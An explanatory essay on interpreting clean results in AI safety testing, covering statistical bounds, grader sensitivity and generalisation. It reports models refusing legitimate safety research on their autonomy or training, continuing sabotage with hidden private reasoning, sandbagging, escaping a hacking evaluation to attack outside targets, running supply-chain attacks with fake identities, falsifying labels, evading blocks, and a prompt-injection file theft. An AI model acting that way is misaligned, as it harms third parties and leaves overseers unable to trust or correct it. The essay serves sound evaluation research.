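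Anthropic's later summary of the narrower findings is harder to accept as it stands. Its 30 June post classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, meaning that they had not reached the core harmful behaviours Anthropic aims to block. But AISI had said its own result sometimes enabled several steps of "malicious agentic tool-calls". Both descriptions could be true if Anthropic was judging how much the outputs added to what other models offer, but AISI's published findings don't establish how much they added.

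### From "universal" to "critical" in the Fable 5.1 card

By September, the main claim had changed. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", and that this was still true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. The phrase comes from a five-level scale, from informational to critical, that Anthropic proposed after the suspension. The score combines how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it.

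Universality is only one of these criteria. A universal jailbreak may not count as critical if it requires great skill to use or if few people could discover it, so "no critical jailbreak" does not rule out a universal one. The card still uses the older wording for Trajectory Labs, but that covers only one contractor's campaign.

The scoring method also makes some clean results easier to obtain. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential gets zero for how easily an attacker can obtain it. A universal jailbreak that a contractor reported privately, as contractors should, would therefore get a lower initial score. Anthropic can raise the final level at its discretion but cannot lower it below the calculated one.

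The first part of the score depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious then, but would score zero now because every scanner can detect it. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it can mislead in comparisons over time, since the number of critical jailbreaks can fall simply because rival models have improved.

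There is still good reason to grade severity. The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly because "jailbreak" covered everything from a harmless answer to a method that could unlock a whole class of attacks. A summary could keep this benefit by reporting how many findings there were at each severity level, as well as that none were critical.

The details for Fable 5.1 show why the lower levels matter. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks, and in four of those sessions the testers eventually had a working exploit. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic counted none of the 11 as a break, because it judged that Fable 5.1 had supplied only material its policy allows and that a weaker model had contributed the critical steps. That judgement may well be right, but the reader should know that the count of zero came after a review by the developer.

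Other tests in the same card are easier to interpret because they have a defined number of trials, so a reader can calculate an upper bound without guessing how many trials an hour of red-teaming represents. Gray Swan's automated attacker produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 11.7% if the scenarios are independent. In a separate test of 200 questions, it obtained useful information on none of the 100 harmful ones and two of the 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses, which gives upper bounds of 2.95% and 6.2%. These figures apply only to that attacker and those kinds of task.

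### Time to first break

A red-teaming campaign that finds a break also measures how long the testers took to find it, called the time to first break. A campaign that finds none gives only a minimum for that time, because the testers might have found a break with another hour of work, or might never have found one.

Leaving out the campaigns that found no break would make a system look weaker than it is. Suppose one team breaks a system after 4 hours, another after 30, and a third finds nothing in 74. The two successful times average 17 hours. If the discovery rate is constant, the proper estimate is all 108 hours divided by the two breaks, or 54 hours per break. Leaving out the successful campaigns would be a more serious error, because readers would see only 74 hours without a break.

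The time one team takes to find a break is a very rough estimate of the average. If a team succeeds after 4 hours and the rate of success is constant, the 95% interval for the average time runs from about 1 to 158 hours. The fortyfold difference in expert effort that AISI found between two models may be similarly rough. If it came from one campaign on each model, and discovery times varied as much as a constant rate implies, two equally strong systems would differ by at least that much about 5% of the time. Real searches may vary less, because even a good team needs some time to develop an attack, and the difference would then be stronger evidence that one model is harder to break. AISI also limits its finding to certain categories of malicious request.

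The measure also depends on what counts as the first break. For AISI's campaign against Fable 5, a report could record a break within hours if answers to single questions count, or none for more than two days if only complete long tasks do.

AISI warned that the time and effort it spent were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of these safeguards. Its results were interim, its testing window was short, and it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. Adapting methods takes time even when the safeguards are weak. A team that has already attacked similar systems may also succeed sooner because of what it learned. The fairest comparison would give several similar teams the same tasks, tools and prior knowledge for each system, and publish how long every campaign took, including those that found nothing.

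### Stopping rules and repeated repairs

The bound for a fixed number of trials assumes that testers do not use the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 1%. A run of 299 trials without a failure would be enough. If one trial fails, the team can continue to 473 trials, where the ordinary upper bound for one failure also falls below 1%. If a second trial fails before then, the team can continue to 628 trials, and after a third failure to 773.

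If a model's true failure rate is exactly 1%, each of these four tests, planned on its own, would pass it at most 5% of the time. A team that tries them in turn will pass it about 11% of the time, and more often if the team is willing to keep testing for longer.

A campaign with no failures at all is an exception. A clean run gives an upper bound of 1% only if the model gets through the first 299 trials without failing, and the chance of that is the same whether the team planned to stop there or decided to on the day. The bound holds as long as the team counts from the first trial, does not restart the count after a failure, and would have reported any failure it found.

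When testers build on their earlier attempts, stopping can still lose important information. When Anthropic released Fable 5, AISI was modifying its attack and thought the changes might make it work on complete long tasks. Under the constant-rate model, only the hours worked would matter, not this progress. But a clean result is much less reassuring from a team that is close to a break than from one that has run out of ideas, even if both have worked for the same time. A summary of a clean campaign should therefore explain why it ended and how far the testers had got.

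Patching a system between rounds can also make a clean result misleading. Suppose a team runs 100 trials, patches whatever it finds and repeats the test until a round is clean. If each patch blocks only the exact attack that succeeded, the true failure rate may barely change. If the rate stays at 3%, a single round has a 4.8% chance of being clean, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of ten rounds will be. Reporting only the last round would give an upper bound of 2.95%, below the true rate.

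However, a developer need not keep counting failures it has actually fixed, because the repaired system is a new system and should get a new test. The last round of testing can support an ordinary bound if the team sets the length of the round beforehand, uses attacks that did not guide the repair, and reports the result whatever it is. Readers also need the number of earlier rounds, because a system that needed nine repairs probably has more weaknesses to find. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier covers the method in the Amazon report, so it is evidence that the repair works but very little evidence about other methods.

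### Tests that remain valid whenever they stop

Anytime-valid statistical methods let testers check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. With an ordinary p-value, a tester who checked continuously and stopped when it looked significant would eventually reject any hypothesis, including a true one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies anytime-valid methods to audits in which the tester chooses each new case in response to earlier results. Such audits often use only 10 to 50 cases.

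The method works like a series of bets against the hypothesis being tested. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each result in turn, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, the tester cannot expect to profit, whatever the betting strategy and whenever the betting stops. The running total is called an e-process. Ville's inequality implies that if the hypothesis is true, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis when the total reaches 20, with the usual 5% error rate, without choosing the number of trials in advance.

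Suppose the hypothesis is that each attempt has at least a 1% chance of failure, and the tester bets that the chance is 0.5%. Each clean trial multiplies the total by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each failure halves it. With no failures, the total reaches 20 after 595 trials, compared with 299 for the ordinary test. One failure adds about 138 trials. This test takes longer, but it lets the tester continue after a failure without losing the guarantee.

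A tester could instead bet everything on seeing no failures. The total would then take 299 clean trials to reach 20, as many as the ordinary calculation requires, but a single failure would permanently reduce it to zero. This also shows why a clean run needs no correction for when it stopped.

Zhou and colleagues use such bets to test two opposing hypotheses at once. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share, ε, of all inputs and on which the model's average score is below a chosen threshold, q. The hypothesis about the model is that it has no failure modes. The hypothesis about the auditor is that, from some point within a budget of m trials, the model's average score will be below q on every group the auditor picks.

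Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis shows that it has passed this particular audit. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, their procedures reached one of these conclusions after as few as 20 observations and outperformed tests planned in advance.

Passing the audit does not by itself show that the system has no failure mode, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, but only if the auditor's strategy is certain to converge on a failure mode whenever one exists. They suggest combining expert knowledge, which helps when there are few trials, with an automated search that will eventually cover the whole space. They also warn against calling a system robust because a weak auditor found no failures.

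A red team can use the method to decide when to stop, but the result still depends on the testers' skill. A universal jailbreak may also be too rare to count as a failure mode under this definition, because it can depend on unusual wording that almost never appears in a system's ordinary traffic. Testers could define the inputs as attacks instead of ordinary requests, but they would then need to decide which attacks to include and how common each one is.

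## Failures that occurred but were not counted

An upper bound on a failure rate depends on an accurate count of failures. If a model gives six harmful answers in 1,000 trials and the grader notices none of them, the report will show a failure rate of 0% and an upper bound of 0.30%, which is half the 0.6% rate that occurred. A different method of calculating the interval would not correct this, because it would use the same count.

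### Missed failures and false flags

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it catches. If the true failure rate is p and the grader never flags a harmless answer, each trial has probability sp of being recorded as a failure, and the chance of recording no failures in n trials is (1 − sp)^n. The 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is therefore the bound for a perfect grader divided by s, or about 3/(sn). If 1,000 trials produce no recorded failures, the bound is 0.30% with a perfect grader and 1.5% with one that catches a fifth of failures. Ten such trials with the weaker grader can't rule out any failure rate at 95% confidence, because even a model that failed every time would have an 11% chance of no recorded failures.

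Grading can have a sensitivity of only 0.2 even when no stage misses more than half of the failures that reach it, because the losses compound. Suppose a language model flags half of the real failures, the testers have time to read half of what it flags, and they recognise 80% of the real failures they read. Only 20% of the real failures would reach the final count.

Graders also flag harmless answers as failures. A grader that does this for 0.5% of harmless answers will record about five false failures in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader catches every real failure, it will record about six failures, of which only one is real.

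If f is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags, testers should expect to record failures at the rate

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The two errors can cancel out. With s at 0.2 and f at 0.5%, a model with a true failure rate of 0.62% will also have a recorded rate of 0.62% on average. But in 1,000 trials, about five of the six flagged answers are harmless, and the grader misses about five real failures. A developer who used the flagged answers to repair the model would mostly be studying harmless answers.

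*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a grader's mistakes can make the measured failure rate too high or too low, depending on how common failures are. In the paper's example, a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This makes a model look better than it is if more than a quarter of its answers are wrong, and worse if fewer are. Failures are usually rare in safety tests, so a small recorded count may well be too high. A count of zero can't be too high, so the only possible grading errors are missed failures.

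### Correcting the count by hand

Solving the equation for the true failure rate gives

p = (r − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models. People label a calibration sample that the grader has also judged, and comparing their labels with the grader's gives estimates of s and f. The confidence interval must then account for uncertainty from both the calibration sample and the test.

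That uncertainty can be large. Suppose a grader flags eight answers in 1,000, catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers. The corrected failure rate is 0.38%. But if the 0.5% comes from one mistake on 200 harmless answers, its 95% interval runs from 0.01% to 2.8%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero, which is impossible, to 0.98%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real example from a check on whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of one kind of grader error was based on only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

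When only a few answers are flagged, people can read all of them and remove the false flags, so the testers no longer need to estimate f. If three of the eight flagged answers are real failures, dividing the remaining 0.3% by the sensitivity of 0.8 again gives 0.38%.

However, reading flagged answers can't reveal the failures that the grader passed. To estimate sensitivity, testers have to give the grader answers they know to be failures, which is a positive control for the grader. The table below shows how the result of this control changes the upper bound for a clean record of 1,000 trials. The limits on sensitivity and the recorded rate each have 97.5% confidence, so the combined bound still has 95%.

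| Known failures that the grader caught | Sensitivity could be as low as | Upper bound for no recorded failures in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% | 0.53% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% | 0.38% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | 0.52% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% | 2.9% |

A grader that caught all of 10 known failures supports about the same bound as one that caught 80 of 100. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also allows for the uncertainty of a small test, using a Bayesian calculation that does not treat a grader with no observed misses as perfect. In the paper's example, the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to establish even the direction of the difference.

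Testers usually have to get the known failures from somewhere other than the model under test. If a model fails in 0.1% of trials, people would have to label about 20,000 of its answers to find 20 failures. Testers can use failures from an older model or write some themselves, but they then assume that the grader is equally good at spotting the new model's failures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Fiedler measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of positive and negative cases that the grader labels correctly. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, it scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. The correction divides by this score, so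 at 0.09 it magnifies any error more than tenfold. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

Lee and colleagues point out that the correction stays valid when the calibration sample has a different share of failures from the test, an advantage this criticism does not affect. Testers can therefore add known failures to the sample. The correction requires only that the grader's error rates stay the same, which testers can check by including failures from several models and seeing whether the grader catches a similar share of each model's failures.

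A grader's sensitivity needs to be measured even when its agreement with human graders is high. If 1% of answers are harmful, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human 99% of the time and has a sensitivity of zero. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on raw grader scores, however good the agreement looks. He recommends prediction-powered inference, which measures the average gap between human and model grades on a small labelled sample and uses it to correct the results for the full test. His package requires at least 15 human labels. That minimum is of little use when the grader has found no failures, because 15 random answers from a model with a 1% failure rate have an 86% chance of including none. A grader that passes everything would then agree with the human on every answer in the sample, and the method would make no correction.

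Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in tests of dangerous abilities. It drew 1,000 test transcripts at random, from the final training run and several other versions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade them. Except in one evaluation, where some versions often refused, a researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever its scores reached set thresholds, and attributed every case to grader error. The system card gives no figure for how much real sandbagging the grader would catch. Anthropic acknowledges that the check would probably have missed subtle sandbagging if the model never put its intention into words. The bound of 0.30% for 1,000 clean trials therefore applies at most to sandbagging obvious enough for Sonnet 4 to detect.

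### Checks that never ran

A clean record can also come from a test that did not run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate that controlled whether a new version of monitoring software could be released. On one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds, although one of its sections had run neither of its two checks and another had run six of eight.

The cause was a database that nobody had set up in the test environment. Every check that needed it stopped with an error, and the software correctly marked those checks as unavailable. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and passed. In the section where no checks had run, it counted violations in an empty list. The gate kept passing builds this way for about two weeks.

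Jeon's repair added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release as a violation does. The gate also now compares the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, which it calculates from the check definitions. The next build failed on the same six of eight that had been passing for two weeks. Jeon recommends testing any such gate with an input on which nothing runs. He found the same fault in one of his own tools, which reported success after scanning no files. He had read its code several times without noticing the fault.

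He also proposes that a count of zero should carry a label that explains how it arose:

- **Unviolated:** the check ran and found no violation. For example, a grader read 1,000 answers and none was harmful.
- **Unreachable:** no input could have produced a violation. An agent without access to e-mail can't leak a file by e-mail, however many times testers try to make it.
- **Unexecuted:** the check did not run, perhaps because the grading service was down.

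Zero recorded failures support an upper bound on the model's failure rate only if the model could have failed and did not. Many tests will mix answers that meet this condition with answers that don't. If testers send 300 prompts and 100 of the answers never reach the grader, n is 200 and the upper bound for a test with no recorded failures rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. The 1.5% bound still assumes that the lost answers were similar to the rest. Refusals are short and harmful answers can be long, so a system that drops answers over a length limit may selectively remove the failures.

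Jeon's case comes from one anonymous company, concerns a system that outsiders can't inspect, and did not involve an AI safety evaluation. He says his examples can't show how common the fault is. But any evaluation that drops failed runs before counting violations can go wrong in the same way, and readers can rule this out only if the report gives both the number of trials planned and the number graded.

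Confirming that every check ran does not show that each one worked. Jeon's repaired gate did not test whether the software's detectors could detect their intended targets, and separate work later found one that was triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points.

### What "confirmed" means in the AISI sabotage study

The AISI case study on sabotage of safety research shows how much can depend on human review. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In each scenario, the tested model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and received a task, such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A second language model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant could sabotage the task by deliberately doing it badly.

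A language-model grader, given notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, flagged a small share of the transcripts. People read flagged transcripts and judged all of them false alarms. In most, the model had chosen a poor approach but given a reasonable justification for it. Souly and colleagues could not completely rule out that some of this was sabotage, but their best guess was that the model had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

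"No confirmed instances" therefore means that no human reader was convinced that a flagged transcript showed sabotage. This standard is sensible, because counting the false alarms would have meant accusing the models on weak evidence. But it resolves borderline cases in the model's favour, and one would expect a competent saboteur to have a reasonable justification ready. According to the caption to the chart of flagged transcripts, people reviewed a subset of them, so some may have had no human reader.

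The grader's sensitivity is unknown. Souly and colleagues explain that the grader was hard to tune because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. They could have created some, for example by instructing a model to sabotage the tasks secretly, and then measured how often the grader detected it. Such sabotage might be easier to detect than spontaneous sabotage, but even a rough detection rate would help readers judge the result.

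UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary covering the three Anthropic models, reports "no instances of research sabotage" without mentioning that the grader flagged transcripts. A reader would assume that the count was zero from the start, but it was zero only after review.

### Trials with no chance of failure

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused the research tasks, much more often than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did. A model that openly refuses a task cannot secretly sabotage it, so the refused trials could not have produced the failure the testers were looking for.

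Souly and colleagues show the refusal rates in charts but do not state a total number of trials in the text, so readers can't use the text to calculate an upper bound on the sabotage rate. Anthropic's figures suggest how much refusals could matter. After AISI reported the problem, Anthropic built its own set of reasonable safety-research requests and found that the Claude 4.5 models refused around 60% of them, compared with 14% for the later Opus 4.6. If testers gave 300 tasks to models with these refusal rates and found no sabotage, the result would be based on about 120 attempted tasks at the higher rate and about 258 at the lower rate.

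| Share of tasks refused | Tasks attempted | Upper bound per task given | Upper bound per task attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 14% | 258 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 120 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Both bounds are correct, but for different failure rates. The bound per task given is for how often a request for help ends in sabotage, with refused requests counted in the total. The bound per task attempted is for how often the model sabotages work it has agreed to do, which matters more to a company that relies on the finished work. Both bounds are higher if the grader misses some sabotage. If the grader's sensitivity were 0.2, the bound for 120 attempted tasks would be 12%.

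In the AISI study, the simulated user could go back to an earlier point after a refusal and try a different approach, so the model could refuse on one branch of a scenario and cooperate on another. Such a scenario still gave the model a chance to commit sabotage. The right denominator is therefore the number of scenarios in which the model attempted the task on at least one branch. A refusal rate averaged over all branches does not give this number.

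A more serious problem is that the refused tasks were not a random selection. Souly and colleagues found that models refused mainly because of the research's purpose. The models often objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy, and sometimes to taking part in their own training. These are the tasks a model would seem to have the strongest motive to sabotage, so we can't assume from a clean record on the accepted tasks that it wouldn't sabotage the refused ones.

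Open refusal is mildly reassuring, since a model that wanted to undermine the work could do so more effectively by accepting it. But Anthropic found that users could often get past these refusals just by rewording the request. In AISI's autonomous scenarios, where no user was present, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often signalled completion without attempting the task, then sometimes did it after two or three automatic reminders. Testers could report a separate count of trials in which a model objects and then does the work anyway, since these are especially informative about sabotage.

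Refusals cause a different problem in tests of dangerous ability, because a model that refuses gets the same score as one that can't do the task. Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual refusals, but these versions can refuse too. In the sandbagging check on Opus 4.5, Anthropic set apart one evaluation, which tested whether the model could help someone evade DNA order screening. The two most recent helpful-only versions often refused to take part in it. Anthropic did not consider this a major problem, because earlier versions had refused less than 10% of the time and performed about as well on other biological tests, and its safety decision did not depend on this evaluation. Without those earlier versions, a low score would have been very little evidence that the model lacked the ability.

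## Whether a clean result holds outside the test

Even if testers count every failure correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate applies only to the model version, tools, instructions, safeguards and kinds of request they tested. People will use the system under other conditions, and the bound doesn't limit the failure rate there unless testers also assume something about how that rate relates to the one in the test.

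### Why more trials do not help

Kaur gives a short proof that a clean test result can't, on its own, rule out any failure rate in use, however high. The proof uses a model that always fails on one group of inputs and never fails on anything else. If that group is extremely rare in the test but makes up nearly everything users send, the test result will almost certainly be clean, yet the model will fail nearly every time in use.

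The missing assumption can be precise. For example, testers might assume that no kind of request is more than K times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most K times the rate in the test. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate in the test, so if K is 10, the bound for use is 5.7%. If users send a kind of request that the test never includes, no value of K is large enough and there is no bound.

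Testers can also divide use into a share w that resembles the test and a remainder they know nothing about. If U is the upper bound from the test, the failure rate in use is at most

w × U + (1 − w)

because the model could fail on everything in the remainder. If the test covers 90% of use, 520 clean prompts give a bound of 10.5%, and 10,000 clean prompts give 10.03%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the tenth of use that nobody tested, and more prompts of the same kind can't reduce it.

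### Benchmarks and ordinary requests

To find out how closely benchmarks resemble real use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, by the words in each prompt and by a neural network's representation of its meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

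Kaur acknowledges a large limitation in the comparison. The collection samples ordinary use, and most ordinary requests are harmless, so a set of harmful requests ought to look different. A benchmark could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and she thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

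On two other distance measures Kaur used, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real queries. She concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant region, but these distances alone are equally consistent with two benchmarks that cover different regions.

Similar wording is not the same as a similar failure rate either. A model might refuse a forbidden request however a user phrases it, and then the difference in wording would be harmless. But Kaur cites published attacks that succeed by translating a request, putting it in the past tense or presenting it as role play. Testers therefore have to try some other phrasings rather than assume that a refusal carries over to them.

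### One model in two interfaces

Claude Opus 4.6's clean prompt-injection result in a constrained coding environment did not carry over to a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 0% across 200 attempts in the coding environment but 17.8% for a single attempt in the graphical interface, where the model also used extended thinking. VentureBeat reported that safeguards reduced the graphical interface's rate at the 200th attempt only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

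The most generous reading of the coding result treats the 200 attempts as independent trials, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate per attempt. The single-attempt rate in the graphical interface is about twelve times as high. The bound is valid for the coding environment, but another 10,000 clean attempts there would only lower it and wouldn't give a buyer any evidence about the graphical interface. The number of attempts can't explain the difference, since one attempt in the graphical interface succeeded more often than 200 in the coding environment.

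A real product can also differ from the test closest to it. Anthropic had reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded within 200 attempts per scenario in a computer-use test. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor stole a user's files by hiding an instruction in a document. According to VentureBeat, the attack also worked against Opus 4.5. The earlier test may not have included the route that Cowork gave the attacker.

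### Two accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a better-behaved successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's launch claim that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that fits this claim, but gives a rate of 55.4% for Sol at the highest reasoning effort. The 48% may come from other effort levels or a different test.

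OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark in which a model retrieves a hidden string, called a flag, to prove that it has broken into a target. As a trap, or honeypot, OpenAI placed a second flag in the infrastructure around the test, which the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI developed this honeypot test after an incident in July, when its agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

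Astra never attacked the honeypot. It solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases and otherwise failed without cheating. Sol's high rate makes this result more informative because it serves as a positive control, showing that the test can catch a model that cheats. The card's discussion does not give the number of runs, but it reports that Astra showed another behaviour in 0.2% of cases in the same test, which requires more than 400 runs. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on Astra's attack rate would be at most about 0.75%.

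AISI tested the same model before its release and got a very different result. Its testers simulated a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so nothing could reach a real system. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. Some of the attacks were supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers.

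These instructions did not specify whether the internet was in bounds. When AISI rewrote them to exclude it more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%, a thirtyfold reduction in the rate. If AISI had used only the explicit wording and stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about a 67% chance of a clean result.

The table lists several other pairs of tests from OpenAI's card in which a similar change of conditions separates a clean result from a failure.

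| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a honeypot during hard hacking problems | 0% | 55.4% |
| Tries to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 0% | 5% |
| Tries to get round a warning or access error at work | 19% | 64% |
| Attacks outside targets, internet not mentioned (AISI) | 12% (60 of 499) | – |
| Attacks outside targets, internet excluded (AISI) | 0.4% (2 of 500) | – |
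| Falsifies data labels (Apollo Research) | 0.17% (17 of 10,000) | 36% (36 of 100) |
| Falsifies data labels after an explanation of the harm (Apollo Research) | 0% (0 of 20,000) | – |

In the tests with the automatic reviewer and the workplace warning, each trial begins just after something has blocked the model. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra. They differ mainly in where the restriction comes from, but Astra's failure rate is zero in one and 19% in the other, so "Astra respects restrictions" would be a fair summary only of the test with no failures.

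The last two rows come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which had Astra label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. The 20,000 clean runs put an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsified labels, one of the lowest bounds any published safety test could support. But all of those runs included an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause. In runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels at about eleven times the upper bound.

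### Why the two results need not conflict

OpenAI and AISI measured different failures. The honeypot test gave Astra a chance to attack two planted services, while AISI's simulation included a whole internet of software projects and people. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks. Astra may have learned from this to leave a test's own infrastructure alone without learning that unexplained internet access is not permission to use it. The sharp fall when AISI excluded the internet fits that explanation but does not prove it.

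OpenAI warns that the 0% result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority. On 9 September, six days after publishing the card, it expanded this part to say that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Readers who saw only the comparison of 48% with 0% would have missed this caveat.

Later figures show a sharper contrast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports, from an AISI post of 28 September, that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's rate is well above the 60 of 499 (12%) in OpenAI's card. AISI may have changed the scenarios or the version of the model between the two reports. A stricter definition of failure can't explain the difference, because counting only completed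 attacks would lower the rate. The card's figures are safer to quote because they come with counts and a description of the instructions.

The ranking of the models depended on the test. Sol did far worse than Astra with the honeypot and far better in AISI's simulation. This matters more than the exact rates, because people who accept that a test's percentages won't match real use sometimes still trust it to show which model is safer.

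Behaviour similar to that in AISI's simulation has also occurred outside simulation. In an earlier hacking evaluation with live internet access, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents had a list of permitted targets but no explicit rules on how to use the internet. AISI considers the missing rules a possible cause. The simulation's instructions had a similar gap, although the live runs did not involve Astra.

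### Starting sabotage and continuing it

AISI's work on sabotage contains a similar contrast within a single study. Its first case study found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In April 2026, AISI reported a larger round that tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as research agents inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, its method and whether it threatened the model's own continued operation. Each model had to complete a whole task without human help.

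None of the four models sabotaged a task unprompted. The automatic grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers attributed them all to grader error. For each model, no sabotage in 297 scenarios gives an upper bound of 1.0% on its sabotage rate, if the scenarios are independent and the review missed nothing. The two newest models almost never refused, so refusals removed few of their trials from the count.

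AISI then used a separate model to generate realistic histories of an agent sabotaging its work, cut them off at various points and gave them to the tested models to continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its private reasoning did not match what it presented to the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI does not know why.

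The continuation test is more artificial than the unprompted test, since a model may never inherit a history like this, so AISI considers it less direct evidence. But a company that passes tasks between several models could create such a situation by accident, and the 1.0% bound would not apply to it. It is still unknown whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it under untested conditions.

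### When a model can tell that it is being tested

These differences all concern the task, but a model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and it can undermine a clean result only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Current models can clearly tell tests from deployment. When asked, all four models in AISI's sabotage study reliably distinguished its scenarios from real deployment data. Test environments can also reveal a lot by accident. AISI's list of posts describes an experiment, also from April, in which AISI ran an open-source agent inside one of its own test environments. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation and one of its human operators by name.

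Models can recognise a test when asked, but they also think about being tested when no one has asked. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo concluded that, given this much awareness and only three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

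Establishing whether awareness changes behaviour is much harder. OpenAI had another model read Astra's written reasoning and flag runs in which thoughts about grading or monitoring seemed to lead to the good behaviour. The model flagged some runs that had passed OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI acknowledges that reading the reasoning can't establish cause. A model may mention a test and then behave as it would have anyway.

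A simple calculation gives an idea of how much damage awareness could do. Assume that a model recognises a share a of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other (1 − a) × n trials reveal how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound for a clean result becomes about

3/((1 − a) × n)

With *a* at 50.6%, the bound after 1,000 clean trials is about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. This loss would be tolerable, and testers could offset it by doubling the number of trials.

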